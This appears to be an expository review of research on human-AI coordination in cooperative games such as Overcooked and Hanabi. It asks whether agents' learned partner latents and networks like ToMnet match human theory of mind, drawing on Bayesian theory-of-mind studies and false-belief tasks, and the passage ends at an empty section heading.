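# Human-AI Coordination and Whether Learned Partner Models Match Human Theory of Mind

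## Unfamiliar partners, partner latents and theory of mind

Human-AI coordination research studies AI agents that work with people on a shared task. Much of this research uses small cooperative games, because experimenters can swap one player for another and measure how the score changes. Agents that have trained together usually do well, but they have trouble with unfamiliar partners, and people are nearly always unfamiliar to them.

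People cope with strangers partly by working out what the other person wants, believes and can do, a capacity psychologists call theory of mind. Cooperative agents often have something superficially similar called a partner latent, which is a vector of numbers, computed from the play so far, that carries information about the partner. A partner latent can be useful without corresponding to theory of mind. An agent could coordinate well using a crude summary of its partner that has nothing to do with beliefs or wants, and even a rich summary wouldn't guarantee that it played well with people.

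### Shared rewards and conventions

In a two-player cooperative game both players receive the same reward. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a standard formal version. At each time step $t$, player $i$ gets an observation, which may show only part of the game's state, and picks an action using a policy $\pi^i$. The policy is a rule that turns the player's whole history of observations and actions into probabilities over the next action. The two actions together change the state and earn the team a reward $r_t$. The pair's score is the expected discounted sum

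$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Note that $J$ takes two arguments. A policy has no score of its own, only a score with a given partner.

Self-play trains an agent only with copies of itself. The algorithm controls both policies and searches for the pair with the highest $J$. Self-play produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, so it was natural to try it on cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) uses two tiny games to explain why this success does not carry over. The agent gains when an opponent makes a mistake but loses points when a partner does. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and takes a branch that should earn it 3 points, but the human opponent makes a mistake and the agent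 gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent heads for a branch where a sensible partner would earn the team 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

Coordination can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Hu and colleagues imagine two strangers who must each pull one of ten identical levers and who score a point only if they pull the same one. A pair trained in self-play settles on some lever, say the fourth, and scores 1 every time. If another pair, trained separately, settles on the seventh, it also scores 1 every time, but a team made of one player from each pair scores 0 because they pull different levers.

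Suppose one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1. Strangers who pick at random among the nine levers worth 1 will match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so two strangers who both reason this way will pull it and score 0.9. Self-play never finds this solution, because a pair that trains together can always do better by agreeing on a lever worth 1. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, other-play, finds it. During training, other-play randomly relabels the partner's actions and observations in ways that leave the game unchanged, so the pair can't rely on an arbitrary agreement to pull, say, the fourth lever.

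Such an agreement is a convention. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, take the term from the philosopher David Lewis, who defines it as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one workable answer, such as which side of the road to drive on. AI agents also form conventions. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is safe to play. This convention works very well between those agents, but no human would immediately understand it.

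### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the problem in this form, asked which learning rule several firms should all adopt if they build agents separately and cannot discuss the results. Researchers usually measure success by cross-play: they run the same training procedure several times from different random starting points, then pair agents from different runs. A large drop from the self-play score to the cross-play score suggests that the agents will do no better with people.

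Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader problem. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define it by three assumptions. The agent could not coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they behave or learn, and all of them share an objective, though each may also have other goals that do not conflict with it. Their example is drop-in football, where a player joins strangers and has to guess who is a good striker. In many methods, the agent has a set of hypothetical teammate types and updates its belief in each type during play.

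Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. Hu and colleagues define it differently. In their version, the agent has no time to learn about its partner and plays a policy fixed in advance, but it may assume that the partner was designed by someone working on the same problem.

People do not satisfy that last assumption, and each of the two research communities has identified a weakness in the other's approach. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) argues against requiring agents to play well with any competent self-play partner, because the Hanabi policies that excel in self-play overlap little with those suited to coordination. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) argues that agents built to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who have them.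 Human players do have such conventions. For example, Fukushima and Puphal studied games from an online Hanabi community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers.

People can also use labels to coordinate. Two people facing real levers might both choose the leftmost, but *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses games in which the levers have no names or positions that both players could use. A human partner is therefore probably closer to an ad hoc teammate than to a second zero-shot agent. Many researchers now use "zero-shot coordination" loosely to mean cooperation with any partner not seen in training, and this is the useful sense when people are involved.

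### Overcooked

Most of the experiments with agents use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built for this purpose. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with the object in front of it. Carroll and colleagues' original version has five kitchens. Cramped Room mostly tests whether the cooks can keep out of each other's way, and Asymmetric Advantages mostly tests whether each cook takes the job its position favours. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to circulate without blocking each other. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, they do better if they pass onions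 across a counter, which few players think of at first.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents independently in each kitchen and measured how much their scores fell in cross-play. They then repeated the training, except that each episode could begin from a state taken from games between different agents. Each agent still practised only with itself, but it now saw the kinds of kitchen a stranger might leave behind.

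| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Gap | Gap with varied starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from unfamiliar states and had little to do with clashing conventions. An agent that has never seen a plate left on a particular counter, for example, may freeze. The results for Forced Coordination fit this explanation very well. The results for Coordination Ring fit it less well, because cross-play scores roughly doubled but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. Either way, a low score with a newcomer is poor evidence that an agent lacks a model of the newcomer, since the agent may only be unfamiliar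 with the state of the kitchen.

### How a history of play becomes a partner latent

An agent without memory chooses from what it sees now. It can see where its partner is standing but not how long the partner took to get there. A recurrent network adds a memory, a vector $h_t$ called the hidden state, which the network recomputes at every step from its previous value and the new observation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

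The agent then chooses its action from $h_t$. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 128 numbers as the hidden state and a gated recurrent unit as $f$. This common design has learned gates that control how much of the old memory is kept at each step.

Suppose one partner can act every second step and another only every ninth. At the start of an episode, the agent's hidden state contains no information about either. After twenty steps, the fast partner has got much further with the onions than the slow one, so the agent has seen different events with each and its hidden states differ. Almost any recurrent network would show some such difference, so how training shapes the difference matters more than whether it exists. If the best action depends on the partner's speed, reward favours a memory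 that keeps a stable record of speed. Otherwise, any trace the partner leaves in the hidden state is incidental.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their agents only on the game's reward, so any partner latent had to arise as a by-product. Other researchers train one deliberately. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an encoder network compresses a stretch of a player's recorded behaviour into a short vector $z$, and a decoder network predicts that player's next several actions from $z$ and the current observation. The researchers train both networks together on this prediction task, then sort the vectors into clusters, treat each cluster as a type of strategy, and train the cooperating agent to respond to the type. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes a similar latent for games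 in which each player sees only its surroundings, together with a separate network that infers the parts of the partner's state that the agent cannot see.

How a latent was trained affects what we can conclude from its predictions. A latent trained to predict a partner's actions will predict them if the training worked, so good prediction is weak evidence that it resembles human reasoning. Good prediction is more surprising from an agent trained on reward alone, but that agent's latent is harder to isolate because the same 128 numbers also hold whatever else the agent has to remember about the kitchen.

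### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in a 1978 paper about chimpanzees. The term refers to the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do in terms of their mental states. The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, recount the classic story, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The person being tested must say where Maxi will look when he comes back.

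Four- and five-year-olds often answer that he will look in the cupboard, while three-year-olds typically choose the drawer. *What Do You Have in Mind?* explains that in the puppet version, where Anne moves Sally's ball, the experimenter also asks where the ball really is. This control question helps identify children who have merely lost track of the story. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children go from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. A child who guessed would be right about half the time, but the younger children do worse because they consistently give the chocolate's true location.

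When people's beliefs are true, one can predict what they will do by looking at the world and ignoring their minds. The false-belief task rules out this shortcut by using a mistaken belief. For this reason, *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* treats it as the standard test of meta-representation, the ability to represent how somebody else represents the world. The original Overcooked rarely produces false beliefs, since both cooks can see the entire kitchen, so an agent could become very good at it without attributing beliefs to its partner.

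Belief is also only one component. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen in which a human cook stands near the dishes and a finished soup while the agent faces a pot that still needs onions. The most efficient plan has the human turn round for an onion and the agent deliver the soup, but anyone watching would guess that the human is about to pick up a plate. The components of that guess are:

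- Desire: the cook wants the soup served. Wellman and colleagues describe the simplest grasp of desire as seeing that a person has an inner urge towards some state of the world.
- Belief: the cook thinks that the soup is ready. Beliefs are harder to understand than desires because their content can be wrong.
- Intention: the cook is going for a plate, which is one of several ways to get the soup served.
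- Ability: the cook may be quick or slow at carrying dishes.

Bayesian theory of mind, a formal account from cognitive science, treats such judgements as probabilistic inferences from people's actions to the beliefs and desires behind them. Ability is not a mental state, and the usual definitions of theory of mind omit it. Mon-Williams and colleagues include it because people infer one another's strengths and weaknesses when they divide work. That seems reasonable for the study of cooperation, but it means that an agent with a record of its partner's speed has matched the component furthest from what the false-belief test measures.

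### Four senses of match, and three ways to measure them

The claim that a partner latent "matches" human theory of mind could mean any of four things.

- Same behaviour: the latent yields the predictions about the partner's actions that a person would make.
- Same information: the latent contains what a person would have inferred about the partner, such as a goal or a level of skill.
- Same similarities: partners whom people regard as alike have latents that lie close together, and partners whom people tell apart have latents that lie far apart.
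- Same role: the latent affects the agent's choices in the way that a person's judgement about the partner affects the person's choices.

A match in behaviour is the easiest kind to check and the easiest to overrate. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses an agent's network to predict the next state of the kitchen, works out from that where the partner should have moved, and treats the accuracy of these predictions as a proxy for a learned model of the partner. This test compares the agent's predictions with the partner's actual moves, not with the predictions of a human onlooker. A human would get some predictions wrong, and shared mistakes would be stronger evidence of a match than shared successes. An agent can also predict correctly from the partner's habits alone ("this cook always goes left after the pot"), without representing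 the cook's goal.

A latent can also satisfy one of the other senses without satisfying another. For example, it may encode a partner's speed while the agent's choices ignore it, so that it carries the same information as a human judgement about speed but doesn't play the same role. Or suppose two cooks deliver equally few soups, one slow but sensible and the other fast but muddled. Most people would treat them as quite different partners, but a latent that tracks only output would represent them as similar. It would therefore fail to match human similarity judgements even though it predicts the team's score well. The senses are not fully independent, since a latent can hardly play the role of a judgement about speed unless it carries some information about speed.

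Comparing predictions requires no access to the agent's insides. The remaining senses do, and each has its own tool.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that tests whether a property can be read from an agent's internal activity. Mon-Williams and colleagues averaged an agent's hidden states up to a given moment, trained a single linear layer to identify the partner's speed at one task from that average, and tested it on held-out episodes. A successful probe bears on whether the agent represents the same information about its partner as a human would, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information.

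Representational similarity is agreement between two systems about which items are alike and which differ. A researcher measures the distance between every pair of partners in the agent's latents, collects a matching set of distances from human judgements or brain recordings, and correlates the two sets. The two systems don't need to share units or coordinates, because the method compares only their patterns of distances.

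The test of whether a partner latent plays the same role as a person's belief about a partner is a causal intervention, which changes the latent and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. If an experimenter changes the latent so that it represents the partner as slow with onions instead of fast, the agent should start fetching the onions itself. Such a test needs a control, because almost any disturbance can spoil an agent's play. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked convention-laden moves in Hanabi, they compared the damage with the damage from blocking equally frequent moves chosen at random. Their study altered the agents' moves and not their latents.

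## How people infer a partner's goals, beliefs and abilities

To test whether a partner latent matches human theory of mind, researchers need a precise account of what people infer about a partner. The most developed account is Bayesian theory of mind. It makes numerical predictions, which researchers can compare with people's ratings and, in principle, with values decoded from an agent's network.

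### Working backwards from actions

The basic formula applies Bayes' rule to an onlooker's judgement of another person's mind:

$$P(\text{belief},\text{desire}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{belief},\text{desire})\;P(\text{belief},\text{desire})$$

- $P(\text{belief},\text{desire}\mid\text{actions})$, the posterior, is how probable each combination of belief and desire is once the onlooker has seen the actions.
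- $P(\text{actions}\mid\text{belief},\text{desire})$, the likelihood, is how probable those actions would be if the person had that belief and that desire. To work it out, the onlooker needs some idea of how minds produce actions. The usual assumption is that people take fairly efficient routes to what they want, given what they think is true.
- $P(\text{belief},\text{desire})$, the prior, is how probable the combination was before the person did anything.

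The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". The onlooker multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every combination, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The same rule works for abilities. Suppose a fast cook acts on any given step with probability 0.5 and a slow cook with probability 0.2, and the two are equally likely at first. The cook then acts on three of the next four steps. A fast cook would produce that particular sequence with probability $0.5^3\times0.5=0.0625$, and a slow cook with probability $0.2^3\times0.8=0.0064$. The priors are equal and cancel out, so

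$$P(\text{fast}\mid\text{3 of 4})=\frac{0.0625}{0.0625+0.0064}\approx0.91$$

If the idle step came second, the onlooker's probability that the cook is fast would go from 0.50 to 0.71, fall to 0.61, and then rise to 0.80 and 0.91. The idle step lowers the probability only a little because even a fast cook idles half the time. The prior matters more. An onlooker who started out thinking that only one cook in ten is fast would end up at about 0.52 after watching the same four steps.

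### The food-truck experiments

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used this approach to model how people infer goals in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They called it inverse planning because the observer reasons from actions back to goals, the reverse of what a planner does. They extended it to beliefs and desires together in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reported the most thorough test.

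In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. Because that truck never appears, they are attributing a false belief to him, which is the kind of reasoning the false-belief test was designed to detect.

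A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the onlooker has to infer beliefs and desires together. Suppose the student would walk past the Korean truck with probability 0.9 if he wanted Mexican food and expected the Mexican truck in the far spot, 0.1 if he wanted Mexican food but expected the spot to be empty, and 0.05 if he wanted Korean food, whatever he expected. If the four combinations of desire and belief were equally likely beforehand, an onlooker who sees him walk past should put the probability that he wants Mexican food at 0.91 and the probability that he expects the Mexican truck at 0.86. An onlooker who already knew that he expected an empty spot would put the probability that he wants Mexican food at only 0.67.

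Baker and colleagues' full model also includes what the student can see:

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\propto\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P\mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

Here $B_0$ is his initial belief, $D$ his desires and $S$ the situation, including where the trucks are. The term $\Pr(P\mid S)$ is the probability that he perceives $P$, which depends on his line of sight. The term $\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)$ updates his belief to $B_1$ based on what he perceives, and $\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)$ is the probability that his next action is $A$. Each step he takes requires a little effort. He usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably he chooses the best.

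In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 animated scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw the path of someone searching for a favourite food cart. They knew the searcher's order of preference but could not see the carts, and judged how likely each of six arrangements was. Participants could hardly answer without considering what the searcher had seen and wanted, although the instructions did not ask about the searcher's mind.

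Baker and colleagues compared their model with three alternatives. TrueBelief assumes the person already knows where everything is. NoCost assumes walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic ignores mental states and predicts the ratings from cues such as movement towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings on scenarios not used to fit the model.

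| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief was bound to fail on beliefs because it cannot represent a mistaken one. Its predictions about desires also got worse, which is more informative because it suggests that people use what someone believes to work out what that person wants.

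MotionHeuristic predicted the belief ratings in the first experiment almost exactly as well as the full Bayesian model did, without representing any beliefs, which is a problem for the Bayesian account. Baker and colleagues reply that MotionHeuristic's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within each, and that they had to fit it separately to each experiment, with 10 weights in the first and 48 in the second. The second experiment is therefore better evidence for the Bayesian model than the belief ratings in the first.

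The 0.91 for desires comes mainly from the model capturing large differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. People's desire ratings varied very little within each type, and once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to those ratings.

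### Working out who is doing which task

A cook with a partner has to work out which job the partner has taken. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, built agents that do this with a method called Bayesian Delegation. Their kitchens resemble Overcooked, but the recipes involve chopping tomatoes and lettuce and putting them on plates.

Each agent keeps a probability for every possible allocation of cooks to subtasks. With two cooks and two subtasks (chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, say), there are four allocations: the cooks can split the subtasks in two ways, or both work on the tomato, or both work on the lettuce. If $ta$ is an allocation and $H$ is the history of play, the agent calculates

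$$P(ta\mid H)\propto P(ta)\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,ta)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the kitchen at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the cooks did. The prior, $P(ta)$, rules out subtasks that nobody can start yet and favours those that the cooks could finish quickly. The likelihood is higher when each cook's move brings the subtask assigned to that cook closer to completion. If a cook with empty hands walks towards the lettuce, allocations that give that cook the lettuce gain probability. The agent then picks the most probable allocation and plans its own next move to fit.

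The agent also infers its own job this way, using only what a third person watching the kitchen could have seen and ignoring its own private plans. This helps the two cooks settle on the same division of jobs, because they reason from the same evidence.

Wu and colleagues tested pairs of identical agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Pairs using Bayesian Delegation took 35 steps on average, and pairs that started with the same prior but never updated it took 38. Pairs of "greedy" agents, which do whatever they can finish soonest and ignore the partner, took 71. Most of the advantage over greedy agents therefore came from sensible initial guesses and the ability to plan a shared subtask, and little came from learning about the partner during play.

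Updating also made little difference on average in mixed teams, where agents were paired with other types of agent. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports averages of 48.3 steps for Bayesian Delegation, 48.8 for agents that update from a uniform prior, and 50.0 for agents that never update. The difference between the first two is smaller than the standard errors of nearly 0.8. Updating helped much more when the cooks had to make a salad in a kitchen divided by a counter. They could assemble the salad in three different orders and neither could make it alone, so agents that did not learn could get stuck, each holding an ingredient and waiting for the other to put one down.

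To compare Bayesian Delegation with people, Wu and colleagues showed 60 participants six short scenes of two agents cooking. As each scene unfolded, participants judged which subtask each cook was doing, making 51 judgements each in total. In one scene, a cook carries a chopped tomato to the counter. At first the cook could be preparing to plate the tomato or going to fetch the lettuce to chop, but after a few more steps plating becomes much more likely. Bayesian Delegation's probabilities correlated more closely with people's average judgements than those of the four alternative methods did. In some scenes, though, it was much more confident than people were.

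This is evidence that the method makes the same inferences as human onlookers, at least about intentions. Wu and colleagues adjusted one parameter to improve the correlation with human judgements, but they did not train the agents on human play. The participants only watched, however, so the comparison does not show whether people make the same inferences while doing a task themselves. It also does not cover false beliefs, because everyone can see the whole kitchen.

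### Separating ability from effort

A partner who contributes little may be weak or may not be trying. Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2023), in *Collaborative decision making is grounded in representations of other people's competence*, argue that people distinguish between these explanations. In their belief-desire-competence framework, each partner considers how much effort both will put in, given the reward and each partner's ability.

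Suppose two people are lifting boxes, and a lift succeeds if a person's strength multiplied by effort is at least the weight of the box. A person with strength 10 who makes 60% of the maximum effort can just lift a box of weight 6, and so can a person with strength 6 who makes the maximum effort. An onlooker who sees only that lift cannot tell who is stronger. If a larger prize then leads one of them to lift a box of weight 10, the onlooker learns that this person had been holding back. Seeing someone lift a light box or fail to lift a very heavy one tells the onlooker little, because most people would have done the same.

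Xiang and colleagues tested the framework in three experiments with 249 people. Participants predicted whether two people would succeed together, chose incentives for collaborators, and decided whom to recruit for a joint task. The framework captured their judgements in all three. The second and third experiments are especially relevant to cooperation because participants had to act on their estimates. When someone is choosing incentives, for example, it matters whether a partner is lazy or already trying as hard as possible, because a larger reward can help only if the partner is lazy.

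People also have to allow for a partner's ability to improve. *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration* describes four experiments, with 396 participants, about choosing whom to train or recruit when workers get better at a job by doing it. The person who is best today may not be the best choice if someone else would learn faster.

These results set a fairly demanding standard for the partner latents that record speed. An agent may learn that its partner rarely delivers onions and sensibly take over that job. A person in the same kitchen might also judge whether the partner is slow, distracted or still learning the controls, and would expect different behavior five minutes later in each case.

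### People playing with agents that infer intentions

Few of these studies put a person in a game with an agent that reasons about intentions. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) did so, with 111 participants and a cooking game similar to Overcooked. In the study, 27 participants played with an agent that planned its own work and ignored its partner's intentions, 28 played with an agent that inferred them, and the other 56 played in human pairs. Everyone played five kitchens for 500 time steps each, and the human pairs were not allowed to talk, gesture or make eye contact.

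The second agent used Bayes' rule to infer the partner's current subtask from the partner's latest action, starting from a uniform prior each time. If both were heading for the same subtask and the partner was closer, the agent gave it up and looked for another. People who played with this agent scored about 122 points more per kitchen than people who played with the other agent (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). A dish was worth 150 points when the order appeared and lost one point per time step, so the gain was roughly one extra dish. The benefit was largest in kitchens with long distances between tasks, where two cooks going for the same onion waste the most time.

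Human pairs still scored highest. Lim and colleagues noticed that some pairs had learned to share a chopping board, with one cook chopping an onion and the other collecting it from the far side. The researchers' agents could not learn this strategy.

This is direct evidence that adding a model of the partner's intentions can help when the partner is a person, but weaker evidence that the agent needs anything like human theory of mind. As Lim and colleagues point out, the agent's coordination rule amounts to leaving a job to the partner if both want it and the partner is closer. They did not test an agent that went by distance alone, without inferring what the partner wanted. Such an agent might have avoided many of the same collisions, so the experiment does not show how much the inference contributed to the extra dish.

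### When adults fail to use theory of mind

People who can infer what somebody else knows do not always use that knowledge. Boaz Keysar, Dale Barr and colleagues had adults move objects around on instructions from a person who was secretly working with the experimenters. The participants knew that some objects were hidden from this person and that the game involved only objects both people could see, but a third of them still tried to move a hidden object. Adults with better memory, more self-control or more motivation are more likely to take another person's view into account, which suggests that doing so takes effort.

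But other experiments suggest that people keep track of what others can see even when they don't need to. Dana Samson and colleagues asked adults how many dots were on the walls of a pictured room. Participants answered more slowly when a person standing in the room could see fewer dots than they could, even though nobody had asked them to think about that person.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill explain these mixed results by proposing that people have two systems, one that is quick and efficient but works only in a limited range of situations, and another that is flexible but effortful. Peter Carruthers instead thinks that a single core ability can account for both simple and complex uses. Celia Heyes doubts that the quick system involves other people's mental states at all, since the figure in the room may just draw the participant's attention to some of the dots.

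None of this has to contradict the Bayesian models, because they describe people's judgements, not the processing that produces them. Baker and colleagues' program considers every combination of belief and desire at once, but they explicitly do not claim that people do. A person could start with no particular assumption about the student's beliefs, use his whole path to work out what he wanted, and then infer what he had expected. This might produce much the same ratings, so a close fit to ratings cannot distinguish such processes, but response times and brain recordings can help.

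This reply explains why a mind might reach Bayesian answers by a non-Bayesian route, but Keysar and colleagues' participants acted on the wrong answer. The best defence of the Bayesian models here is that they concern a different situation. Baker's and Wu's participants were onlookers with no other task, and the experimenters asked them directly about someone's desires, beliefs or intentions, or set them a puzzle that depended on these. A person playing a cooking game is busy carrying onions and may not think about the partner's mind until something goes wrong.

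Even when people have time to think, they may not mention every belief they could attribute to someone. A Bayesian model can assign a probability to every belief, including many that nobody would mention. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) examines whether people instead pick out beliefs that explain what someone is doing. Participants watched a player look for a blue key to open a blue door and reach a treasure chest, then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs. The player surely believes that the door is blue, for example, but this would not explain why the player walked to one box rather than another.

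An agent could therefore match people's considered judgements about a partner and still differ from what they rely on during play. Conversely, an agent that uses a crude rule about distance might resemble a busy human cook quite closely but fail to predict what that person would say about the partner afterwards.

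## ToMnet: a network trained to predict other agents

Baker and colleagues built into their model the assumption that the hungry student acts efficiently. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) asked whether a neural network could learn how agents behave from examples alone. Their network, ToMnet, takes as input the movements of simulated agents on a small grid and predicts what they will do. Researchers who present learned summaries of other agents as a theory of mind are largely following this paper.

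ToMnet observes other agents but never shares a task with them, and none of them is human. Rabinowitz and colleagues left the comparison with human judgements to future work, so their experiments show what a learned model of another agent can contain but don't test whether it matches the models people form.

### Three networks and one loss

At each round of training, ToMnet receives some past episodes of one agent's behaviour and often the beginning of a current episode. It can see the whole grid and every move, but not the agent's rewards or the program that controls it. It has three parts:

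- The character network turns each past episode $\tau_j$ into a vector and adds the vectors together, $e_{\text{char}}=\sum_j f_\theta(\tau_j)$. The sum is the character embedding.
- The mental-state network takes the current episode up to the previous step, plus the character embedding, and outputs a mental-state embedding, $e_{\text{mental}}=g_\phi(\tau_{0:t-1},e_{\text{char}})$.
- The prediction network takes both embeddings and the current state of the grid, $x_t$. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will take each object by the end of the episode, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to occupy.

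The loss has one term for each prediction, all with equal weight. The term for the next action is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}=-\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid x_t,e_{\text{char}},e_{\text{mental}})$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent really took and $\hat\pi$ is the probability ToMnet gave it. The other two terms penalise wrong predictions about objects and squares in much the same way. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the total.

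This loss has no term for desires or beliefs. The designers named the networks "character" and "mental state" because they expected the first to learn an agent's lasting traits from past episodes and the second to learn its passing states from the current one.

### Random agents and goal-seekers

The first agents had no goals at all. Each had a fixed probability of moving in each of four directions or staying put, and Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how lopsided they are. The best possible prediction is easy to calculate here. If an agent has taken action $a$ on $n_a$ of $N$ occasions, Bayes' rule gives

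$$P(\text{next action}=a)=\frac{n_a+\alpha}{N+5\alpha}$$

Suppose ToMnet sees an agent move left once. In a population with $\alpha=0.01$, most agents have one strong habit, and the probability of another left move is 0.96. With $\alpha=3$, agents are much less predictable, and the probability is 0.25. ToMnet learned to approximate these Bayes-optimal values from examples, and when it was trained on both populations, it learned to allow for both. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that this is unsurprising for a network trained to predict. The experiment tests whether ToMnet's predictions match an ideal calculation, rather than those of a human observer.

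The next agents each strongly preferred one of four objects, received a small penalty for every move, and planned the best route. After observing one past episode of an agent, ToMnet made predictions for a new grid that broadly fitted what the agent did. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar embeddings. This is relevant to the "same information" sense of match, because a person watching would presumably have worked out the favourite object too.

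They then penalized a fifth of the agents heavily for each step, so those agents usually went for the nearest object. If an agent had taken a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in the new grid. If it had taken a short path to a green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take something nearby. The second prediction is sensible, because an agent that takes the nearest object may like it or may just be avoiding a longer walk.

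### What the embeddings contribute

The next agents were harder to predict. They were themselves neural networks, trained to visit a subgoal and then take a favourite object. Some were blind, some could see a 5 × 5 window around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on another 120. The table gives its losses (lower is better) on the new agents, with and without each source of information.

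| Networks used | Next action | Object taken | Squares occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Prediction and character | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Prediction and mental state | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

An action loss of 1.12 means that ToMnet typically gave the true action a probability of about 0.33, and a loss of 0.73 means about 0.48. The mental-state network improved predictions of the next action but added very little to predictions about the object, which depend mainly on the agent's lasting preference.

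Rabinowitz and colleagues also shuffled the character embeddings, so that ToMnet predicted one agent's moves using another's character. The action loss rose from 0.73 to 1.69, slightly worse than the 1.61 ToMnet would get by giving all five actions equal probability. Shuffling the mental-state embeddings raised the loss to 1.20. This crude causal intervention shows that the predictions depend on both embeddings. It provides little evidence about the "same role" sense of match, because ToMnet makes no choices of its own that a judgement about character could affect.

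The character embedding now had eight dimensions, and at first the researchers could find no clear structure in it. They then penalised the network for storing more information than it needed. After that, two dimensions separated the three kinds of agent, two more separated the favourite objects, and the other four went unused. The embedding also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

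This experiment is the closest to the "same similarities" sense, but its standard was how the agents had been built rather than how people would group them. A person might have grouped the blind and forgetful agents together as clumsy. The effect of the penalty also shows that a change to the training loss can greatly rearrange the distances between latents, which complicates comparisons with human similarity judgements.

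### The false-belief test

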